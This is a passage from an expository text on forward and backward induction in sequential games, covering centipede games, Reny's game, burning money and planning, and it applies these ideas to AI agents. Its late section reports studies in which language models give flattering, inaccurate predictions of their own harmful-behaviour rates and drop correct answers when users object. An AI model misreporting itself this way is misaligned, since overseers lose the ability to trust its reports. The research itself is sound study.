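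The strategies that fit this condition are called extensive-form rationalizable, and repeated elimination finds them, starting from all strategies. In each round, a strategy survives only if it is a best reply, at every position it allows play to reach, to some set of beliefs about the opponent. At each position, those beliefs must give probability 1 to opponent strategies that survived the previous round, if any of them can lead there. If none can, the beliefs must give probability 1 to the strategies left after the latest round in which at least one could.

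In the four-move game, the procedure takes four rounds.

| Round | Reason for the elimination | Ann's remaining strategies | Bob's remaining strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob gets 6 by taking at move 4 and 5 by passing | Take at 1; take at 3; always pass | Take at 2; take at 4 |
| 2 | Ann expects Bob to take at move 4 | Take at 1; take at 3 | Take at 2; take at 4 |
| 3 | Bob expects Ann to take at move 3 | Take at 1; take at 3 | Take at 2 |
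| 4 | Ann expects Bob to take at move 2 | Take at 1 | Take at 2 |

At the start, Bob expects Ann to take at move 1. If she passes, he looks for the most sophisticated strategy that fits her move, which is to pass once and take at move 3. He concludes that Ann is rational and knows he would take at move 4, but thought he might pass at move 2. He therefore expects her to take at move 3, so he takes at move 2. Battigalli and Siniscalchi reach the same result in a centipede game with the same ranking of outcomes.

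Bob takes on both this reading and the slip reading because he expects Ann to take at move 3. On the slip reading he expects this because she has recovered from an error, whereas on this reading he thinks she passed in order to take at move 3.

### The same path with different strategies

Battigalli showed in 1997 that extensive-form rationalizability leads to the backward-induction path in perfect-information games without relevant ties. Battigalli and Siniscalchi later identified the beliefs behind this result. They showed that players follow the path if they are rational and have common strong belief in rationality, and if the model contains every belief a player could hold. *The Logic of Backward Induction* (Arieli and Aumann, 2013) describes the original proof as complex and deep, and gives a simpler version that uses a weaker notion of rationality.

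Unlike Aumann's 1995 theorem, this result doesn't require infallible knowledge, but it covers only the moves actually made. Battigalli and Siniscalchi use a game devised by Reny to show that the deliberate reading can contradict backward induction at unreached positions. The game has the same tree as the four-move centipede game but different payoffs: (3,0) if Ann takes at move 1, (1,2) if Bob takes at move 2, (2,1) if Ann takes at move 3, (0,3) if Bob takes at move 4, and (4,0) if both always pass.

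Under backward induction, each player again takes at every move. Bob prefers 3 to 0 at move 4, Ann then prefers 2 to 0 at move 3, Bob prefers 2 to 1 at move 2, and Ann prefers 3 to 1 at move 1.

Now suppose that Ann passes and Bob looks for her purpose. She can't have meant to take at move 3, because that would give her 2 and she could have taken 3 at move 1. She can do better than 3 only if both players keep passing to the end, which would give her 4, so her pass is rational only if she believes that Bob would foolishly pass at move 4. Bob therefore expects her to pass again at move 3. He passes at move 2 so that he can take at move 4 and get 3. Ann can foresee this, so she takes at move 1. The game ends at (3,0) as before, but Bob's strategy is now to pass at move 2, whereas under backward induction he would take.

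*Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome* (Perea, 2018) explains why the paths still agree. Eliminating strategies in a different order can change which ones survive, but it doesn't change the path of play, and backward induction amounts to one of the possible orders. In Reny's game, one order deletes Bob's pass at move 4, then Ann's at move 3, then Bob's at move 2, and finally Ann's at move 1, which leaves Bob with the strategy of taking at move 2. In its first round, the full procedure deletes Ann's strategy of passing once and then taking at move 3, before Bob can use it to explain her pass. *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability* (Heifetz and Perea, 2015) proves the agreement directly.

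Reading Ann's move as deliberate gives Bob no guidance if nothing could justify it. If taking at move 1 gave her 5, no belief about Bob would make passing rational. Strong belief in her rationality would then not restrict what he expects at move 3, so he could reasonably take or pass. If he read her pass as a slip, he would still take. Perea (2010) makes the same change to a different example and gets the same result.

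Bob's response also depends on how much of the history he knows. He would take if he thought Reny's game began at move 2, but he passes when he learns that Ann gave up 3 to get there. Meier and Perea (2024) regard such reversals as a defect. They propose a concept that combines both readings, under which learning about earlier moves can narrow a player's conclusions but never completely overturn them. An AI agent that joins an interaction partway through, or has lost part of its record, could face this problem.

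### Changing one's mind about what Ann wants

Ann's unexpected move may mean that her preferences differ from what Bob assumed. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea 2004), players always regard an opponent's move as rational, and explain surprises by revising their beliefs about the opponent's preferences as little as possible. The size of a revision is the number of pairs of outcomes whose ranking it reverses. If there is common belief in these principles, each player's only optimal strategy is the one from backward induction.

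In the four-move game, Bob initially thinks that Ann prefers (2,1) to (1,4) and expects him to take at move 2. If she passes at move 1, he can explain it by reversing only his belief about that pair, so that she prefers (1,4) to (2,1). He can still believe that she prefers (4,3) to (3,6), so he still expects her to take at move 3, and he takes at move 2.

But someone who prefers (1,4) to (2,1) is giving up 1 so that Bob can have 3 more. If Ann is that generous at move 1, she may well prefer (3,6) to (4,3), which is the same trade. She will then pass again, so Bob should pass too. Perea acknowledges that, more generally, his measure can give the wrong answer if some outcomes resemble others, because it assumes that the rankings are unrelated. If players only have to update their beliefs by the rules of probability, without keeping the changes small, his model allows every strategy that survives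 the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure, which deletes weakly dominated strategies once and then strictly dominated ones repeatedly. Ann and Bob can then both pass once, as they can under common certainty of rationality.

### A game in which the outcomes differ

In games with simultaneous moves, the two readings can lead to different outcomes. Suppose Ann can leave with a payoff of 2 or enter a second stage with Bob. If she enters, they each choose red or blue without seeing the other's choice. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if both choose red, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3 if both choose blue, and both get 0 if their choices differ. This second stage is a "battle of the sexes", in which both players want to match but Ann prefers red and Bob prefers blue. Bob's payoff if Ann leaves doesn't affect the argument.

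| | Bob chooses red | Bob chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves | Ann gets 2 | Ann gets 2 |
| Ann enters and chooses red | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann enters and chooses blue | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann enters and both players choose red. In another, Ann leaves because both would choose blue if she entered. Blue is a best reply to blue, so subgame perfection does not rule out the second equilibrium.

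Under the deliberate reading, Bob notices that Ann can get at most 1 by entering and choosing blue. She has just turned down 2, so if she is rational, she must intend to choose red. Bob therefore chooses red. Ann foresees this and enters, so the outcome is (3,1).

Under the slip reading, Bob considers only what a rational Ann would choose from now on. Either colour is sensible for her, depending on what she expects him to choose. If custom favours blue, he can dismiss her entry as a mistake and choose blue. Ann foresees this and leaves with 2. The slip reading also allows (3,1), and it allows (0,0) if Ann enters wrongly expecting Bob to choose red. Meier and Perea have proved Perea's 2010 conjecture that every outcome permitted by forward induction is also permitted by common belief in future rationality, though the reverse need not hold.

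In Battigalli and Siniscalchi's analysis of this game, suppose Bob starts out believing that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose blue. Together these beliefs imply that she will leave. If she enters instead, he can keep either belief but not both. Forward induction requires him to keep believing that she is rational and conclude that he was wrong about what she expected.

Bob can draw this conclusion only if he regards other expectations as possible. In *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012) consider a society where everyone takes for granted a convention about who gets their way. For Ann and Bob, the convention might be that Bob always gets blue (the paper reverses the roles). Under this convention, Ann cannot hold any belief that would make entering rational. If she does enter, Bob has no rational explanation for her move and may keep choosing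 blue. Common strong belief in rationality is then compatible with Ann leaving. Her entry works as a signal only if the model contains a wide enough range of beliefs, which is why Battigalli and Siniscalchi require it to contain all possible beliefs.

Another argument for forward induction does not refer to belief revision. It starts from the requirement that a solution stay the same when a player gains a strategy that only duplicates the payoffs of strategies she already had. In *On Forward Induction*, Govindan and Wilson (2009) prove that, in two-player games where nobody forgets anything, this requirement and a suitably strict form of backward induction together imply forward induction. On their account, someone who accepts backward induction but rejects forward induction must think that redundant strategies can affect the solution.

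Ann takes a risk if she relies on Bob to follow this reasoning. Entering and choosing red gives her more than 2 on average only if the chance that he chooses red is above two thirds. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose either colour, entering gives her 1.5 on average, so she should leave.

Experiments with people give forward induction mixed support. In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) tested a game with an outside option in which forward induction conflicted with backward induction based on a conspicuous, less risky equilibrium. The backward-induction solution fitted their data much better. In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), 50 students played centipede-like games against a computer that often departed from backward induction at its first move. The students slightly favoured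 the forward-induction reply overall, but when they explained their choices, they mostly talked about their own attitude to risk and the one they attributed to the computer.

### Burning money

*Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) extends forward induction to a battle of the sexes with no outside option. The payoffs are (5,1) if both players choose red, (1,5) if both choose blue, and (0,0) otherwise. Before the game starts, Ann can publicly destroy 2 units of her own payoff.

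If Ann burns the 2 units and then chooses blue, she gets −1 at best, but she could have had at least 0 by choosing blue without burning anything. So if she burns, Bob should expect red and choose red himself, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't burn, choosing blue would give her at most 1, when she could have had 3 by burning, so Bob should expect red in this case too. Ann therefore gets her favourite outcome, worth 5, just by having the option to burn.

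Ben-Porath and Dekel prove this for any game in which the player with the option has a unique best outcome that is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player would do worse by switching alone. They also identify several weaknesses.

What Bob can infer from Ann's choice depends on the amounts she can burn. In a game that pays (90,90) for matching on red and (72,72) for matching on blue, she can guarantee herself 40 by randomising, so burning rules out blue only if she burns at least 32. She would then get at most 58 from red, which is less than the 72 she might get from blue without burning, so Bob can't infer anything if she declines to burn. No single amount solves this problem, and the proof needs a range of smaller amounts.

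The outcome also depends on who can burn money and when. If both players can do so in turn before the battle of the sexes, the one who goes last has the advantage. If they choose simultaneously, both may burn money and still fail to cooperate, even in a game where they agree on the best outcome.

A similar problem affects the outside option. Suppose Ann must give up 2 to enter the game with payoffs of 5 and 1, and Bob can then burn 2 units. By the same reasoning as before, Bob's option to burn signals that he will choose blue. Ann would get only 1 by entering, so she stays out and keeps the 2. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling a future action is "at the least, problematic" if the other player can signal in response.

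Bob also needs more steps of reasoning to interpret an unused option than an actual sacrifice. In laboratory experiments, outside options have clearly affected play, but researchers have found little sign that an unused option to burn money helps the player who has it.

### Noise, bugs and signals from an AI opponent

Research on game-playing programs has mostly developed the slip reading. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, study solutions in which each player allows for tiny mistakes by the others but not by herself. Farina and Sandholm, in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, adapt this idea to a machine that never errs and an opponent who might. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that the standard versions are the wrong basis for strong game-playing agents, and proposes that an agent should assume its opponent is playing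 as rationally as possible given the mistakes it has already seen. This is closer to forward induction, because the agent's view of its opponent depends on the opponent's earlier moves.

If Ann is a language model, her surprising move could have at least three causes. She may have sampled an unlikely move by chance. A bug may have caused it, such as a misread payoff table or a program that sends "pass" whatever she decides. Or she may have passed on purpose. The table gives Bob's best reply in each case, assuming that the bug recurs and that blue is the customary choice in the game with an outside option.

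| Cause of Ann's move | Four-move centipede game | Reny's game | Outside-option game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Take | Take | Blue |
| Repeating bug | Pass | Pass | Depends on the bug |
| Deliberate choice | Take | Pass | Red |

Random sampling matches Selten's trembling hand well, because a fresh draw decides each move. However, the chance of a second surprise is not necessarily small, since a model can be nearly certain at one position and undecided at another. A bug fits neither reading, so Bob should not expect good play from now on or look for a purpose behind the move.

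Bob has to weigh these causes by how common they are. In the game with an outside option, red is better for him only if the chance that Ann chooses red is above three quarters, because matching on red pays him 1 and matching on blue pays him 3. Suppose some agents in Ann's position enter deliberately and choose red. The rest mean to leave but enter by accident 1% of the time, then follow custom and choose blue. Bob should choose red only if more than about 3% of all agents in Ann's position enter deliberately. If accidents happen 10% of the time, that threshold rises to about 23%. Forward induction is therefore more useful against opponents that rarely make mistakes.

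No published experiment appears to test forward induction in language models. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) studies signalling in games with successive moves, but leaves tests on actual language models to future work. The closest experiments examine whether models can learn about an opponent from its past behaviour. In one condition of *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a model can look up its opponent's choices in earlier games against other players, and must infer how deeply the opponent reasons. Bob must instead interpret a single costly move within the current game.

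*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models language-model agents as learners who infer an opponent's strategy from its moves, and concludes that they eventually reach equilibrium play in infinitely repeated games. The result concerns the path play actually takes after many observations, whereas Bob has seen only one move, at a position he didn't expect to reach.

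Even a model that forms a good estimate of its opponent may not act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined models' internal activity during games with incomplete information. Researchers could recover the opponent's strategy much more accurately from this activity than from the models' own statements, but the models didn't reliably retain this information or consistently use it to choose their moves. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose internal activity the researchers couldn't access, the corresponding gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three. Models also gave the most weight to the beginning and end of an interaction. An opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, defecting in the middle, and cooperating again before the final moves.

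*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 in the battle of the sexes without an outside option. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred option and failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two. GPT-4 is much less capable than current models, so this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a costly signal.

*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) describes a design that Balkenborg and Nagel used with people, and a direct test of language models could borrow it. Chance first decides whether the players face the full game, in which Ann can leave, or go straight to the battle of the sexes. If a model in Bob's role chose red more often after Ann had voluntarily given up 2 than after chance had put her in the battle of the sexes, it would be responding to her decision to enter. Researchers could also lower Ann's outside payoff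 to 0.5. Entering would then make sense whichever colour she planned to choose, so a model using forward induction should stop treating her entry as a sign of red.

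## Agents that predict their own future moves

Both Ann and Bob have to predict Ann's later moves. At move 1 she compares taking with passing, and the value of passing depends on what she would do at move 3. In Aumann's model, each state contains a full strategy for Ann, and the model assumes she knows it. An AI agent would have to forecast its later moves, and its forecast could be wrong.

### Plans as beliefs about oneself

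Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012), in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, start from the fact that players choose one move at a time, rather than giving a machine a strategy to execute for them. At move 1, Ann can't yet choose what to do at move 3. If she could bind herself, even secretly, doing so would be a move and would belong in the game tree. Her "strategy" can therefore only be her plan, meaning her beliefs about what she would do at each of her positions.

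In their model, a state of the world consists of the moves the players actually make and the beliefs each player would hold at every position. These include beliefs about the player's own moves and about the other player's beliefs. There is no further fact about what Ann would do at a position that play doesn't reach.

Battigalli and colleagues call a player materially rational if she satisfies two conditions, rational planning and material consistency. Rational planning concerns only beliefs. Ann begins with her beliefs about Bob's responses, solves her own decision problem from the last move to the first, and gives probability zero to any move of hers that is not optimal at its position. Material consistency requires that, along the actual path of play, she never makes a move to which her plan gave probability zero.

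An agent can violate either condition without violating the other. A program violates material consistency if it forecasts that it will take at move 3 but then passes because it sampled an unlikely output. A program violates rational planning if it correctly forecasts that it will pass at move 3 even though it expects to get more by taking.

### How Ann's certainty about herself weakens her belief about Bob

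Battigalli and colleagues illustrate these definitions with two firms, Ann and Bob, that each choose a low or a high output. Ann chooses first, and Bob sees her choice before he chooses. Their payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob chooses low | Bob chooses high |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses low | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Ann chooses high | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob does best by choosing the opposite of whatever Ann chose. So under backward induction, Ann chooses high, Bob chooses low, and Ann gets 3. The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which Bob's strategy is to choose high whatever Ann does, so Ann chooses low and gets 1. As in the chain-store game, this equilibrium depends on a threat Bob would not want to carry out.

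If states contained full strategies, Ann's belief that Bob is rational would be enough to rule out the threat, because she would be certain that his strategy is to respond to a high output with a low one.

Suppose that states contain only paths and beliefs, and that Ann is certain she will choose low. Her belief that Bob is materially rational implies that he will respond to her low output with a high one. It implies nothing about how he would respond to a high output, because she has given that event probability zero, and the rules of probability don't determine what she should believe if it occurs. She can therefore believe that he would respond with a high output too, leaving her with nothing. Given that belief, low is her best choice, so she chooses it, as she predicted. Both players are materially rational, and Ann correctly believes that Bob is, but she gets 1 when she could have had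 3.

If Ann had given even a tiny probability to choosing a high output, her belief in Bob's rationality would have applied to his response. She would then have expected a payoff of 3 from a high output and chosen it.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that in games that are two moves long and have no relevant ties, play follows the path of some Nash equilibrium if players are materially rational and believe that the others are. They also show that every Nash path can arise this way, even when the players have correct common belief in material rationality.

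There are two ways to recover backward induction in the two-firm game. Ann can strongly believe in Bob's material rationality, so that she would still believe in it after surprising herself with a high output. Alternatively, she can believe that Bob plans rationally, strongly believe that he acts on his plans, and satisfy own-action independence, which requires that her beliefs about Bob's way of thinking don't change merely because of which move she made.

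Battigalli and colleagues show what can happen without own-action independence. Suppose Bob can leave with 1, or stay and pick left or right while Ann does the same, with neither seeing the other's choice. If he stays, he gets 3 if they pick differently and nothing if they match. If the probabilities he gives to Ann's choices don't depend on his own pick, either left or right is worth at least 1.5 on average, so he should stay. But if he thinks she is more than two-thirds likely to match him whichever side he picks, he expects less than 1 from both and leaves. This belief would be strange for most players, but two copies of one program might have good reason to hold it.

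### Common belief in longer games

In games of three or more moves, correct common belief in material rationality doesn't even guarantee a Nash path. Battigalli and colleagues show this with a three-move centipede game, and the same construction works in the four-move game.

Ann surprises Bob by passing. He becomes certain that she will pass again, so he passes too, and Ann, who planned for this, takes at move 3. The game ends at (4,3), although the only Nash path is for Ann to take immediately. Play could go the same way under the common certainty that Dekel and Gul describe.

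Here the players predict their own moves explicitly and correctly. Ann does what she planned at moves 1 and 3, and Bob does what he planned at move 2. Each plan is optimal given the player's beliefs. At the start of the game, both players are certain that both are materially rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They are right that both are rational, but Bob is initially wrong about Ann's beliefs and plan, and therefore about her first move.

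Aumann's 1998 theorem also requires good choices only at positions that play reaches, yet it implies that Ann must take at move 1. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because Aumann's players have knowledge and so can't start out certain of something false. Samet (2013) confirms in *Common belief of rationality in games of perfect information* that the 1998 theorem fails when belief replaces knowledge in the definition of rationality. The 1995 theorem, which requires good choices at every position, still holds after the same change.

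Common strong belief in material rationality restores the backward-induction path, provided that the model contains every belief a player could hold. If the model omits some of these beliefs, Battigalli and colleagues can guarantee only that play follows the path of a Nash equilibrium.

### The premises behind the full solution

Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, derive all four instructions of the backward solution, including those for unreached positions. Their states record what each player would do at every position and, separately, what each player plans to do. This lets them define a slip as a move that departs from the player's plan. If Bob reads Ann's pass as a slip, he keeps his belief about her plan and concludes that she didn't follow it. If he reads it as deliberate, he concludes that he was wrong about her plan.

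The theorem covers games of perfect information without relevant ties, and it has four premises.

| Premise | Meaning | What it requires of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning | Players find their best move at each of their positions, from last to first, given their beliefs about the others | Forecasting its own later choices and using the forecasts to choose now |
| Consistency | Players would do what they planned at every position | Making later choices that match its forecasts |
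| Belief in continuation consistency | At every position, players believe that the others will follow their plans from there on, whatever they have done so far | Trusting an opponent to follow its plan just after it has failed to do so |
| Common full belief in optimal planning and in belief in continuation consistency | At every position, players are certain that the others satisfy these two conditions, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on | Staying certain of how its opponent reasons, whatever the opponent does |

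In the four-move game, Bob plans to take at move 4 because 6 is more than 5. At move 3, Ann is certain that he plans optimally and believes that he will follow his plan, so she expects him to take and plans to take first. At move 2, Bob is certain that Ann has worked this out and believes that she will act on it, even though she must have passed at move 1 for the game to reach him, so he plans to take. Ann can follow this reasoning too, so she plans to take at move 1. This establishes only what the players plan and believe, and the consistency premise is needed to conclude that they move as planned.

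Reny showed that common belief in rationality can't survive every surprise. The common full belief used in this theorem can, because it concerns how players think and no move can contradict it. When Ann passes, Bob learns that she didn't do what he thought she had planned, but he can still be certain that her plan was optimal.

Optimal planning also includes an independence condition. Ann's beliefs about Bob must not change just because of her own moves, and her beliefs about herself must not change just because of his. Battigalli and De Vito use the outside-option game to show why. With the payoffs used earlier, Ann gets 2 by leaving and 3 if she enters and both players choose red. Suppose she initially thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob would choose red, but would lower this to 20% if she entered. After entering she would prefer blue, with an expected payoff of 0.8, so she plans to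 leave. But under her initial beliefs, entering and choosing red has an expected payoff of 2.4, and she would like to commit to it, so no plan is optimal under both her initial beliefs and those she would hold after entering.

A program that searches the game tree can satisfy optimal planning automatically, but a language model that picks one move at a time might never evaluate move 3 in advance. Consistency is easy for a deterministic program that, at move 1, runs the same routine on the same inputs as it will at move 3. It is harder for an agent whose later choice may depend on random sampling, a new instruction, or longer reasoning.

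An agent can't obtain the other two premises by examining itself, because they are about its opponent. Whether Bob should trust Ann to follow her plan at move 3 depends, as before, on whether her pass came from a random error or a repeating bug.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its choice

In the two-firm game, Ann chose badly because she was certain she would choose low, which left her free to believe anything about what would follow a high output. Some philosophers deny that she could be certain of her choice while still deciding. Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, quotes Isaac Levi as saying that "the deliberating agent cannot, before choice, predict how he will choose". On this view, deliberation requires treating one's options as open, so nobody can reason towards a choice while already knowing what it will be.

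Bonanno builds a model on this view. The player to move has a belief about what would follow each available move and regards all of those moves as possible. The model specifies beliefs only at positions that play reaches, so it needs no theory of how players revise their beliefs. A player is rational unless she believes that some other move would certainly have given her a higher payoff.

This supplies the missing step in the two-firm game. Ann regards a high output as possible, so if she believes that Bob will respond rationally to whatever she does, her belief covers his response to a high output. She then expects a payoff of 3 from a high output and chooses it.

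For longer games, Bonanno uses a chain of beliefs that runs forward through the tree. Ann believes that, if she passes, Bob will be rational, have correct beliefs, and be certain what would follow each of his moves. She also believes that he will believe the same about her at move 3, and so on. If Ann holds these beliefs and meets the same three conditions at move 1, play follows a backward-induction path. The result covers games with ties, which may have several such paths.

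Bonanno's model doesn't need to describe how Bob would change his mind after a surprise. But its chain of beliefs includes Ann's belief that, after a pass, Bob would expect her to choose rationally at move 3. Much like belief in continuation consistency, this assumption rules out what Ann believed in the example that ended at (4,3), where she expected Bob to think she would pass again.

One objection to Levi's view is that people obviously have beliefs about what they will do. Itzhak Gilboa, whom Bonanno also quotes, replies that people can be quite sure today that they won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow, because tomorrow's decision is in effect a different agent's. Gilboa wants to exclude only the beliefs people have about a choice while they are making it, within what he calls an "atom of decision". On this version, Ann can predict at move 1 what she would do at move 3, which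 is all the self-prediction that backward induction needs. She can't know that the choice she is about to make at move 1 is rational, but she can believe that all her later choices would be.

Even the restricted view is debatable. Someone choosing between the stairs and the lift seems to know, while she is choosing, that she won't leave by the window. Battigalli and De Vito's account suggests another answer to Levi, that a prediction of one's own choice can result from deliberation. When Ann works out what to do at a position, she has already settled her plan for later positions but not for earlier ones. She forms a belief about her move at each position only after she has found the best move there, so the belief can't pre-empt the reasoning.

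Computation imposes a similar order. A program can't decide move 1 by first running its whole decision procedure on move 1, because each run would start another without end. It can run the procedure on move 3 without this problem. An agent can also guess its present choice by a quicker method before it reasons in full, but experiments are needed to test how good such guesses are.

### What the moves can confirm

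Suppose one version of Ann is sure that Bob would take at move 2, and another is sure that he would pass. Both plan to take at move 3 if the game gets that far. The first takes immediately and gets 2. The second passes and, if Bob also passes, takes at move 3 and gets 4. Both have predicted their own moves perfectly. Ann should pass whenever she thinks the chance that Bob will pass is above one third, and being good at predicting herself doesn't help her estimate that chance.

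Ann can also use her moves to check only some of her beliefs about herself. If she takes at move 1 every time she plays, she never tests her forecast for move 3. Bonanno points out a similar limit on beliefs about other players. In his model, Ann can be right about what follows the move she makes, but the model contains no fact that would make her right or wrong about what would follow the moves she rejects.

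An incorrect forecast can therefore lead a player to act in a way that keeps it from being tested. In one of Bonanno's examples, a player can stop and get 1, or continue and perhaps move again later, when one of her options would bring her 2. She expects she would choose badly at that later move, so she stops. Stopping is rational given this expectation, and because she never reaches the later move, nothing contradicts it.

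The same thing can happen in the four-move game. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that Bob would pass at move 2, and expects him to take at move 4. If she correctly forecasts that she would take at move 3, passing now is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and she passes. If she wrongly forecasts that she would pass again, passing now is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so she takes, which ends the game before she can discover her mistake.

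A developer could check Ann's forecast by showing a history with two passes to a copy of her and recording what the copy does. This would correct her beliefs about herself, but she would still need evidence about Bob.

### How well language models predict themselves

Research on this question largely starts with an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence that a model has privileged access to information about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged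 access mixed, citing a 2025 experiment in which models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used 796 items to test models that had no training in self-prediction. In one task, a model had to predict a specified word, from the first to the tenth, of its own answer to a prompt. Scores ranged from about 38% to 60%.

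Another task is closer to Ann's problem. The researchers gave each model ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded its choices over ten runs in which it reasoned at length. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Scores on this task ranged from about 54% to 70%. Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time.

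Naphade and colleagues found that these forecasts predicted GPT-5.2's eventual choices much better than the answers it gave without reasoning did. This could be self-knowledge, but asking for a forecast might also bring a model closer to its reasoned answer just by making it think about the dilemma better. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that asking for a forecast spread attention more widely over the text, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma.

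In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. One of the nine evaluations measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, across different exam subjects. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, the latter with and without reasoning. They calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates for each model, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relationship.

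| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
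| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. A separate model that read the same behavioural record made better predictions than the model the record described (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19). Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the data can't rule out a small one.

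The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model with a similar bias might predict that it would generously pass at move 3 of the centipede game when it would actually take.

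The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Naphade and colleagues mostly ask about a model's response to one particular prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar ask about rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces a single answer does not represent such a rate. Ann's forecast for move 3 resembles the single-prompt case if she knows the exact history and instructions she would face. Her task is harder if she has to imagine a long interaction first. Blandfort and Pawar note that this difficulty may partly explain the weak predictions in their multi-step evaluations, because the models saw only the opening situation.

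Training can improve self-prediction, but it can also change the behaviour being predicted. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. A developer who trained Ann to forecast her own moves would therefore have to measure her moves again afterwards, and perhaps repeat the training until the forecasts and the moves agreed.

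## Small doubts and limited foresight

An agent that predicts its own moves perfectly must still form beliefs about its opponent. Balkenborg and Winter show that if play leaves the backward-induction path, either the first player has chosen badly or she doesn't know whether everyone will choose well later. So if a rational Ann passes at move 1, she must have some doubt about later moves. A small doubt is enough to justify passing, and the amount needed shrinks as the game gets longer.

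### The one-third threshold

In the four-move game, passing at move 1, 2 or 3 risks 1 point for a chance to gain 2. As before, such a pass raises the player's expected score if the chance that the opponent passes next is above one third. Passing is a certain loss only at move 4.

The one third applies to the chance that Bob will pass at move 2, which is what Ann has to judge at move 1. Her doubt about his rationality can be smaller than that, because if she thinks he might be irrational, a rational Bob has a reason to act as if he were.

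### A worked example with a prior of one ninth

Suppose Bob is either ordinary, and maximises the usual payoffs, or a "passer", a program that passes whenever it has to move. Bob knows which he is, but Ann knows only that he is a passer with probability *d*. The solution below is a sequential equilibrium, in which players choose their best move at every position, given their beliefs and the strategies that follow, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

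At move 4, an ordinary Bob takes. At move 3, Ann gets 4 by taking. She expects to get more by passing if she thinks the chance that Bob is a passer is above one third, and less if it is below.

If *d* is below one third, an ordinary Bob has to randomise at move 2. If he always took, a pass would prove that Bob was a passer. Ann would then pass at move 3, so an ordinary Bob could get 6 by passing at move 2 and taking at move 4. If he always passed, Ann would learn nothing from a pass. She would take at move 3 and leave him with 3, when he could have had 4 by taking at move 2.

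An ordinary Bob passes at move 2 just often enough to leave Ann indifferent at move 3. Let *P* be the overall chance that Bob passes at move 2, counting both types. After a pass, the chance that he is a passer is *d*/*P*. Ann is indifferent when this chance is one third, so *P* = 3*d*. She passes at move 3 with probability one third, which makes an ordinary Bob indifferent at move 2.

Since Ann is indifferent at move 3, reaching it is worth 4 to her. Passing at move 1 is therefore worth 1 × (1 − 3*d*) + 4 × 3*d* = 1 + 9*d*. Taking at move 1 gives her 2, so passing is at least as good if *d* is at least one ninth.

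| Chance that Bob is a passer | Chance that an ordinary Bob passes at move 2 | Overall chance of a pass at move 2 | Value to Ann of passing at move 1 | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 11% | 15% | 1.45 | Take |
| 1/9 | 25% | 33% | 2 | Either |
| 1/4 | 67% | 75% | 3.25 | Pass |
| 1/2 | 100% | 100% | 4.5 | Pass |

An ordinary Bob gains more from the doubt than Ann does. When *d* is between one ninth and one third, he gets 4 on average, compared with 1 if Ann takes immediately.

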